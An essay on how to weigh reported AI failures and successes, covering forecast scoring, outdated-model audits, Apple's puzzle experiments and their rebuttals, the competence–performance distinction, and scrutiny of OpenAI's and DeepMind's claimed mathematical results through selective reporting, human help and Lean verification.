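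Scoring forecasts early can also make good forecasters look too cautious. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, about ten will arrive. A journalist who then scores only those ten will find that they all came earlier than the forecaster expected, although the forecaster made no mistake. The survey with a median of 2054 has this problem, because events so far could show that its date was too late but not that it was too early. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date, such as those in the AI Digest survey, don't have this problem, because every question gets an answer on the same day.

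People also use hindsight to pick out old statements that now look foolish or wise, and they read vague ones generously or harshly to fit what happened. Schmidt did not say what would count as a world-class mathematician, and few people would remember the phrase if little had happened in mathematics in 2026. Records are safest when someone wrote down all the questions and answers beforehand and published the misses along with the hits. The tournament and the AI Digest survey meet that standard, but Alexander's list of Pinker's remarks does not.

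Choosing the comparison class is harder, because every claim belongs to several. Counting every promise about AI since 1958, when the Navy promised a walking, talking computer, suggests that AI usually arrives decades late, while counting only benchmark forecasts since 2022 suggests that it usually arrives early. Forecasts about jobs, such as Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, form another class, because they also depend on what employers and regulators do.

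An evaluator should write down two or three plausible classes of earlier claims before looking up how any of them turned out. Take the claim that by the end of 2027 a named model will run a small online shop at a profit for three months without human help. It resembles claims about benchmarks, since a bank balance is easy to check, and those might have come true 70% of the time. It also resembles promises of machines that work for months without supervision, which might have come true 20% of the time. If the evaluator can't say which class is closer, any starting estimate between 20% and 70% is defensible, and tests of that model on similar work should count for more than the choice of class.

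## Judge what a reported failure shows

After making a starting estimate, an evaluator weighs the evidence about the model itself, which is often a reported failure. How much the failure shows depends on how likely a model with the ability would be to fail the same test. The failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability if a capable model would nearly always have passed, but it shows nothing if a capable model would have failed too, perhaps because the question had no answer.

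Judging a claim about AI in general means comparing how likely the failure was if today's best models lack the ability with how likely it was if they have it. Suppose a small model misdiagnoses most of a set of patients. The evaluator might think this result had a 95% chance if the small model can't make such diagnoses and a 20% chance if it can, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly five for "this model can't do it". But the small model might well fail even if the best models would succeed. If the result had a 97% chance when the best models can't make the diagnoses and a 70% chance when they can, the likelihood ratio for "AI can't do it" is only 1.4.

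### Old models and hand-picked questions

Bowman named underclaiming and gave the first full account of it in a paper for researchers who study how computers process language. Bowman thought that many of them had reacted to hype by understating what systems could do, for example by citing old failures as if they described current systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter a reading test so that it fooled the best systems but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the altered one. Two years later a newer model scored 89 and 69. The prize-winning paper's remark about "current deep learning systems" was based on the 2017 result.

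New research can be out of date too. Bowman took a random sample of ten model-analysis papers from a 2021 conference, all on pretrained language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Someone who reads all the recent papers in a field will therefore find new models' successes alongside old models' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes can't be real.

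Researchers can have a good reason to use an older model, since doing so makes it easier to check an effect others have reported. But several of BERT's successors worked in almost the same way, so researchers who used BERT could often have repeated their experiments on a newer model with little extra effort.

Some test sets also guarantee that a particular model fails, because researchers ask people to write questions until they find ones it gets wrong, and keep only those. If a model answers 9,900 of 10,000 questions correctly, a test made of the other 100 gives it a score of zero. An equally good model that makes unrelated mistakes would score about 99% on the same test. Such tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman points out that the score doesn't show how able the model is. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test if the questions were matters of judgement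 on which people disagree. Yet later papers cited low scores on one such test as evidence that language models ignore negation.

Underclaiming probably has causes other than hype, since anyone who proposes an improvement to language models has a reason to describe the existing ones as badly flawed. Bowman argues that underclaiming can backfire on people who want to limit harm from AI. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their correct warnings that it is biased.

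### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far published tests lag behind the best models. They searched a large index for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and used a language model to pick out 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks. Medicine was the largest field, and others included law, education and coding. They compared the strongest model in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

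In the median paper, the tested model scored 10.45 points below the best one available, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score was rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap amounts to roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about four points a year. Researchers had tested the best available model in 17% of the papers. In early 2026, the most commonly tested model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

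Readers of many of the papers also couldn't tell how far the results applied. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models as a class, and that this was becoming more common. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of those with accessible full text stated whether it was on, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may have no way to learn that the study used a small model with reasoning and web search switched off.

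Gringras and Salahshoor checked papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning for three faults: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported settings, and a conclusion about AI in general without any human comparison. They found all three in 8.9% of papers, or 36.8% under a looser definition of the last fault.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text say when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose their models more carefully, but the assumed date may also be too late for many papers. If researchers usually finished testing a year before publication, the median gap for the whole collection would be 3.83 points, close to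 the figure for papers with stated dates. Much of the ten-point gap may therefore come from slow publication rather than from a choice of weak models.

That matters for judging the researchers, but it helps their readers little. The median gap is 14.84 points when measured to the date of publication instead, and the gap keeps growing for as long as people cite the paper.

The audit also does not show that any of these papers is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a paper can be far behind the frontier and still be correct, and they did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models. Some weaknesses persist from one model to the next. They also did not find that sceptics chose older models, since papers with negative conclusions were about as far behind as papers with positive ones. But if an old model passed a test, newer ones can probably pass it too, whereas an old model's failure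 leaves open what newer ones can do. The literature will therefore tend to make AI look weaker than it is, even if positive and negative papers are equally out of date.

### The elicitation gap

Even the newest model can fail because of how the tester used it. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performed in a test and how well it would perform if the tester used it better.

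Small losses can add up to a large gap. If a tester makes nine poor choices and each removes 10% of the model's remaining performance, the model keeps only 0.9^9, or 39%, of its full performance. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine changes for the worse, such as less reasoning and a poorer scaffold, would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. That estimate is very rough. Only three of the nine steps come from measurements on the benchmark itself, and each of those compares different models as well as different settings. The steps may also overlap, since a model with more time to reason may have less need of a good scaffold.

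The elicitation gap can become an excuse, because someone defending a model can always say that a better prompt would have worked. The objection deserves weight once somebody names a specific change to the prompt and shows that it helps, or at least explains why it should.

### What Apple's researchers tested and found

The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments shows how much can depend on such details. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tasks that they could make harder without changing the rules, and that models were less likely to have seen in training than standard mathematics benchmarks. They chose four puzzles:

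- **Tower of Hanoi**, the puzzle with disks and pegs.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. They paired Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each solution, and a single illegal move made the whole solution a failure.

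On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

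Two further results seemed to point to a more fundamental problem than the difficulty of the puzzles. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write shorter ones, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same point.

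Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether "The Illusion of Thinking" was "a knockout blow" for language models. It would be one only if the failures showed a lack of ability, that lack extended well beyond the paper's four puzzles, and later models shared it. Shojaee and colleagues wrote more cautiously that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning.

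### The objections and Apple's replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, came out within days and blamed the collapse on the design of the experiments. Lawsen wrote it partly as a joke and listed Claude Opus, an AI model, as the first author. Its objections still need answers, and some are much stronger than others. Shojaee and colleagues responded to the main criticisms in a revised version of their paper.

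**Did the models run out of tokens?** Opus and Lawsen overestimated how many tokens the puzzle requires. They assumed that a model had to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, at about five tokens a move. A puzzle with *n* disks would then take roughly 5(2^*n* − 1)² tokens, and the models would hit their limits at about the size where their accuracy collapsed. But for eight disks the formula gives about 325,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 solved that puzzle in 18.2% of attempts with a limit of 64,000. The prompt asked for a complete list of moves for each solution the model considered, not a new list after every move. At five tokens a move, one list takes about 1,300 tokens for eight disks and about 20,000 for 12.

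The objection is sound for much larger puzzles. A list of moves for 15 disks would take about 164,000 tokens, so no model with a limit of 64,000 could write it. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. They also found that the models usually made their first mistake long before they could have run out of space. With eight disks, the first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten, within about the first 100 of 1,023.

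Opus and Lawsen cite a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to keep the answer short. A program that only checks moves would count this as a failure. The models' early mistakes suggest that stopping was not the main problem in Apple's tests. But a learned tendency to avoid very long answers might explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, since it could lead a model to cut its reasoning short on a puzzle it might otherwise have solved. We can't tell from the number of tokens alone whether this happened or the model was unable to use more reasoning.

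Nobody can solve River Crossing with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three people. The original experiments included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure, even if the model correctly said that there was no solution. Every model fails them whatever its abilities, so those results have a likelihood ratio of exactly one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles, but a striking failure remains. They pointed out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve. In one example with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated a legal move as breaking the rules.

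**Should the models have had tools?** Opus and Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but they ran too few trials to give a precise figure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program is well known and probably appears in the training data. They compare a model that uses it to a student who uses software to solve an integral in an exam meant to test understanding of integration.

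Each side is right about a different ability. Anyone who needs a Tower of Hanoi solution should let the model write a program, and its failure without one hardly matters to them. Someone who wants to know whether the model can carry out a long procedure by itself has to test it without a program. But failing that test doesn't justify a headline that the model can't solve the puzzle.

**Did the models fail even with the method in front of them?** Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method for solving Tower of Hanoi brought no real improvement. This looks damaging because following a method should be easier than inventing one, but the models probably knew this method already, so supplying it may not have told them anything new. To address this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no real improvement. But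 the method they supplied for Checker Jumping was a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends. It doesn't specify the next move, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have had a lot of work to do. The experiment suggests that the models struggled to carry out long procedures, but the Checker Jumping part is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

### What small mistakes can explain

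A model's success rate can collapse on long puzzles without any sudden loss of ability. The table extends the earlier ten-disk calculation to other puzzle sizes and other values of *p*, the chance of getting each move right, again assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
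| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the chance of success with one more disk is the old chance squared, multiplied by *p*. This makes the decline look sudden on a chart, even though the model is equally reliable at every move. A small improvement in reliability also moves the apparent limit a long way. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of success at ten disks from almost zero to about one in three.

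DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern fairly well. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies it got about 99.3% of moves right. Squaring 18.2% gives about 3% for nine disks, and a model with that chance of success would fail all 25 attempts 43% of the time. A collapse between eight and nine disks therefore needs no special explanation.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea, that randomness in a model's choice of words caused the collapse. When they removed the randomness, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness was not the main cause. This result doesn't rule out small mistakes, because a model without randomness can make the same mistake every time. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is always the same puzzle, so without randomness, 25 attempts should produce nearly identical answers, and a tester would learn little more from them than from one.

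Small independent mistakes can't explain everything. If they were equally likely at every move, the first one would come about as far into a 12-disk solution as into a 10-disk one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so it seems to have become less reliable at each move as the puzzle grew. River Crossing is even harder to explain this way. If mistakes were independent, a model that solved an 11-move puzzle only 5% of the time would get each move right about 76% of the time. A model that bad at single moves is probably struggling to find legal moves at all, rather than making occasional slips.

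Opus and Lawsen suggest that River Crossing is harder because it requires searching among many possible moves, while each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues think the models may have seen few examples of River Crossing in training. Either could be right, and both explanations mean that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

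The failure still matters to someone who needs a thousand steps in the right order, because the answer will be wrong whatever caused the mistake. But knowing how errors accumulate helps identify what might fix the problem. A scaffold could ask for one move at a time, put each question to the model three times and take the majority answer. If the model is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right 99.97% of the time, which raises the chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle from 0.003% to about 74%. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

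### When a failure counts against an ability

Psychologists and linguists have long faced the same problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the language. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies the distinction to language models. It gives the example of an expert who makes mistakes in a badly lit room but still has the ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

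On their account, a model can do something if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They say a model "tries" a task when the task is the best explanation of its output, which does not assume that models have intentions. A tester can check this by changing the question. The answer should change if the tester changes a detail that matters, such as the peg where the disks have to end up, but not if the tester only rewords the instructions. A model that writes the same apology whichever peg the tester names has not attempted the puzzle.

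Refusals are poor evidence that a model is unable to do a task. Companies train their models not to write hate speech, and the models usually refuse, yet some prompts still get them to produce it. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly changes how often a model attempts such a task, not how well it does when it tries. Prompts can affect either one. A few solved examples may show the model which task to attempt, while an instruction to reason step by step makes the attempt more likely to succeed.

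Harding and Sharadin turn their account into a procedure. The tester runs many versions of the task under several sets of conditions, and uses a rule fixed in advance to discard any answer that was not an attempt. Without such a rule, a model's supporters could dismiss every wrong answer as not a real attempt. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds under any of the tested conditions, and lacks it if there are no conditions under which it would. If the tester has to discard most of the answers, the rest are weak evidence for either conclusion.

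Nobody can try every set of conditions, so how much a failure shows depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to work. A capable model could easily fail on one prompt written in an afternoon. But if several teams, including people who wanted the model to succeed, spent months on prompts and tools and all failed, a capable model would very probably have worked for one of them.

What a failure shows also depends on what counts as the same model. Harding and Sharadin treat prompts and simple settings as conditions, but suggest that a very complex scaffold creates a new system. A scaffold that calls a model thousands of times and compares the answers may solve a puzzle that the model can't solve in one response. If it does, that refutes the claim that AI can't solve the puzzle, but it doesn't show what the model can do alone.

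For someone choosing a product, performance in ordinary use may matter more than hidden ability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a filter that perfectly blocks a harmful kind of output. The model still has the general ability to produce that output, but the product doesn't. If a hospital's software doesn't let doctors turn on a reasoning mode, failures without that mode count fully against the software but much less against the model inside it.

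By this standard, Apple's experiments are good evidence that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions in one response without tools, and that they struggled with short River Crossing puzzles. Neither a lack of space nor the impossible cases can explain the failures on those short puzzles. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the models could not reason, since the models solved many smaller puzzles and a capable reasoner can still make a mistake in a thousand moves. The results provide very little evidence about models in late 2026. Sébastien Bubeck has said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He has an interest in the answer, but anyone with access to those models can check his claim in an afternoon.

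### A checklist for reported failures

1. **Could any model have passed?** Check that the task has an answer and that the model had enough space to give it. If not, ignore the failure.
2. **How did the researchers choose the questions?** If they kept only those that some model got wrong, ignore that model's score and be wary of the scores of similar models.
3. **Which model failed, and when?** Compare it with the best model available now, not the best one on the day the paper came out.
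4. **Which settings and tools did it have?** If the paper doesn't say whether reasoning was on, allow for the possibility that it was off.
5. **Did the model attempt the task?** Read some of the failed answers, and separate refusals and unfinished answers from wrong ones.
6. **How many steps did it have to get right?** Work out what success rate per step would produce the reported score.
7. **Who tried to make it succeed?** Give more weight to a failure that survived different prompts, repeated attempts and the efforts of people who expected the model to pass.
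8. **Does the conclusion match the test?** A failure without tools counts against a claim about unaided reasoning, and hardly at all against a claim about what a person can get done with the model.
9. **How often would a capable model have failed this test?** Write down a rough percentage, and another for a model without the ability. The ratio between them is what the failure adds to the starting estimate.

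## Judge what a reported success shows

Judging a reported success means asking how likely the report would be if the model lacked the ability. Naming the capital of Peru is almost no evidence that a model can reason about geography, because a model that had only memorised the answer would also give it.

Staff at OpenAI announced in October 2025 that a model had solved problems posed by Paul Erdős, but their claim was almost no evidence that AI could do new mathematics. A similar announcement from the company in May 2026 was very strong evidence.

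### Ten problems that someone had already solved

On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that somebody else had solved it 20 years before. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), the mathematician Mark Sellke followed with a post covering ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that these had been open for decades.

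The claim became stronger through small changes of wording. Bubeck had put "solved" in quotation marks and explained why. Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate, but only readers who knew the list would understand it. Weil turned this description of the list into a claim about what mathematicians had solved. The word "found" made this easier, because it can mean either looking up a solution or working one out. The Decoder points out that Bubeck also used the phrase "found solutions", although he knew what the model had done.

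The list was a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. He called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post, and colleagues who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

A model that was good at searching but unable to prove anything new would have produced the same ten solutions. The likelihood ratio for the claim that GPT-5 could solve open problems was therefore close to one. But the episode was good evidence that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature well. It found papers that Bloom, a specialist, had missed while compiling the list, even though authors often use different terms for the same idea. Bloom called its literature searching "already useful and impressive enough".

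### The unit distance problem and local smoothing

In 1946 Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which is to find the greatest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) such pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. As *n* grows, the ratio of pairs in these arrangements to pairs in the grid increases without limit. OpenAI (2026) reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

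The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference is a number of size 1, so the construction needs a number system with many such numbers. The model used a sequence of ever larger number systems, which contain far more numbers of size 1, and mapped the result back onto the plane. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the ingredients to earlier work but describes the use of ever larger systems as new.

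OpenAI released the proof together with that paper, in which nine outside mathematicians give a simpler version of the argument and comment on it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the work to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

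Five months later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the models proved it in all dimensions. The models produced the final proof on October 18, 2026 and put it into Lean the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI made the manuscript public.

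The models could not have found a solution to either problem by searching. If they had only written plausible nonsense, it would have had to get past nine specialists in May and, in October, a program that checks every logical step. Both reports would therefore have been extremely unlikely if the models could not do new mathematics.

### Was the answer already available?

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, repeated Weil's mistake on Christmas morning 2025, when he announced that a language model had autonomously solved Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone to search the literature harder. By January 4, he and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

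Results from Google DeepMind suggest how often this happens. In January 2026 a team led by the company reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. According to Quanta Magazine, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so 69% of those 13 problems already had answers. Someone who hears that AI has solved an obscure problem from such a list should assume at first that an old solution may well exist.

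The unit distance problem was different, because many mathematicians had worked on it and most believed the opposite of what the model proved. The essay *A Discovery by Accident?* recounts that Bloom included it in a list of ten notable Erdős problems on April 16, 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the result. He did so partly to correct the impression that such problems were all trivial puzzles nobody had tried. His statement is better evidence than a similar one made after the announcement, when people had a reason to make the problem sound hard or easy.

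The equivalent risk with a benchmark is that the model's training data included the questions and answers. A tester can reduce this risk by writing new questions after training ends, or by changing the details of old ones.

### How many attempts were there, and who chose this one?

A genuine success can still give a false impression of how often the model succeeds. The table shows how much is known about four releases of mathematical results.

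| Release | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not given | 10 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 6, 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The shares don't measure progress, because the problems differed. DeepMind's May team, for example, used only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. OpenAI counts only 63% of its 372 results as full solutions, which lowers its share to about 6%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that an earlier announcement put the success rate at 45%.

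OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the August results as "a selection". Willison (2026) noticed that the company had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown confirming that there had been failures on other major problems.

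Leaving out failures also makes each success seem less expensive than it was. OpenAI said the computing needed to solve its ten problems cost about $2,000 in total, but that figure covers only the problems it solved. DeepMind's May team put the cost at "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If each of its 353 attempts cost $300, the total comes to nearly $11,800 for each of the nine solutions.

Selective reporting is much more misleading when a model could pass by luck. A model that guesses the answers to ten true-or-false questions has a one in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a thousand people each try it once, there is a 62% chance that at least one will see a perfect score, and that person is the most likely to post about it. A model can't produce a correct long proof by guessing, so failed attempts at one matter only for judging how often the model succeeds or what it costs.

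The best protection against selective reporting is for someone else to choose the problems beforehand. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems in a challenge written by outside mathematicians, so readers knew how many problems it had tried. A company that chooses its own problems can still publish how many it tried. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asks companies to explain how they chose the problems and how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. It also asks for the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost.

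OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later. For its October 6 release of 372 groups of math results, it said that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. This implies that about nine in ten produced nothing the company chose to release. The next day, Marcus (2026) still complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". His complaint that outsiders did not know the procedure was stronger, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

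### How much did people help?

People usually contribute something to a model's reported success, even if they only choose the problem and tidy the text. Their help weakens a claim about the model's ability when it includes something the model supposedly worked out itself. One way to judge this is to ask whether someone who had no idea how to solve the problem could have given the same help.

Barreto and Price's method passes this test. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier. Price then had a fresh copy of the chatbot check the model's solution, and repeated the process. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final proofs, so the central ideas are unlikely to have come from him. The hints that two researchers gave Gemini on olympiad problems in 2025 are different, because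 a useful hint usually requires some idea of the solution.

Accounts of the May result differ on this point. Alon and colleagues write that an internal model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But in an email included in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that mathematicians had identified the counterexample within a long transcript and extracted the key parts. If so, the mathematicians did some of the work, because recognising a good idea among many bad ones is part of mathematics.

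The companion paper is the better source because its authors studied the proof, although they presumably relied on OpenAI for how the model produced it. They quote a line from the model's chain of thought about the number systems used in the proof: "Number fields deserve a closer look." So the central idea was already in the model's text before anyone edited it. The human contribution seems to have been even smaller for most of the results released on October 6. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of them came from one AI agent answering one prompt.

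### Who checked it, and what did they check?

OpenAI invited the nine mathematicians to comment on the May proof, and a company can choose reviewers who are likely to be kind. That risk matters less here than it would for a product review, because the nine publicly endorsed a complete proof that any specialist could read, and an error in it would have damaged their reputations.

Two groups later put the May proof into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines, and another system, Aleph Prover, produced one of about 33,000. Both versions assume the same two earlier results without proving them, so neither check would catch an error in those results. The group with the shorter version compared its statements of the two results with the published sources by hand.

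Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions and definitions, but not that these match the problem people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every bridge of a certain design is safe, but mistypes the definition so that no bridge could satisfy it. Lean would accept a proof that all such bridges are safe, and also a proof that they all collapse. So a person has to read the formal statement, even if nobody reads the thousands of lines of proof.

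Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is easiest when the statement is short. One of the October 6 results, which the full proof superseded in November, was a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the result's formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function involved, which leaves little room for a trick. But four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems across the collection. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

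A Lean proof can also be correct without verifying the argument in the paper published with it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution did not match the paper's argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the problem is solved, but the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument.

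The same article reports OpenAI's claim that its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Unlike the local smoothing proof, this one can't be checked by outsiders, because OpenAI has kept its 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with it. OpenAI's record over the previous months makes the claim believable, but for now outsiders have to take the company's word for it.

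### Does the test measure what its name says?

Most reported successes are test scores, and an accurate score may not show what the test's name suggests. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, whose definition was vague or contested. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models.

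Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on the contest and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so calling the result a score for "mathematical reasoning" would overstate what it shows. An evaluator will often learn more about what a benchmark measures from reading ten of its questions than from its name.

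Scores on the AIME are also less stable than they look. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that scores on mathematics benchmarks shifted with the wording of the prompt, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and even the hardware. When they retested recent training methods under the same settings, most methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, improved scores far less than earlier papers had reported.

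A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a company could announce a gain of nearly seven points when its new model gets just two more questions right than the old one. But if the two models were equally good, with an even chance on every question, the new one would still lead by at least two questions about 35% of the time. If the new model were really better, a lead that size might appear 70% of the time, so seeing one would only double the odds that the model is better rather than equally good.

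The announcements about mathematics also used some generous labels. The October 6 release included solutions to 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems had ranked the problems. Solving open problems is also only part of what mathematicians do. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts told OpenAI a proof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The counterexample was strong evidence that AI could solve a famous problem by combining existing ideas in a new way, but weaker evidence that it could create a new branch of mathematics.

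### One success, or twenty in a row

Even a valid, honestly reported test can leave a model's reliability very uncertain. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each of 200 independent tries, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^200), and should fail about 196 times. Someone who hears only about the success can conclude that the model has done the task, but not that it can do it reliably.

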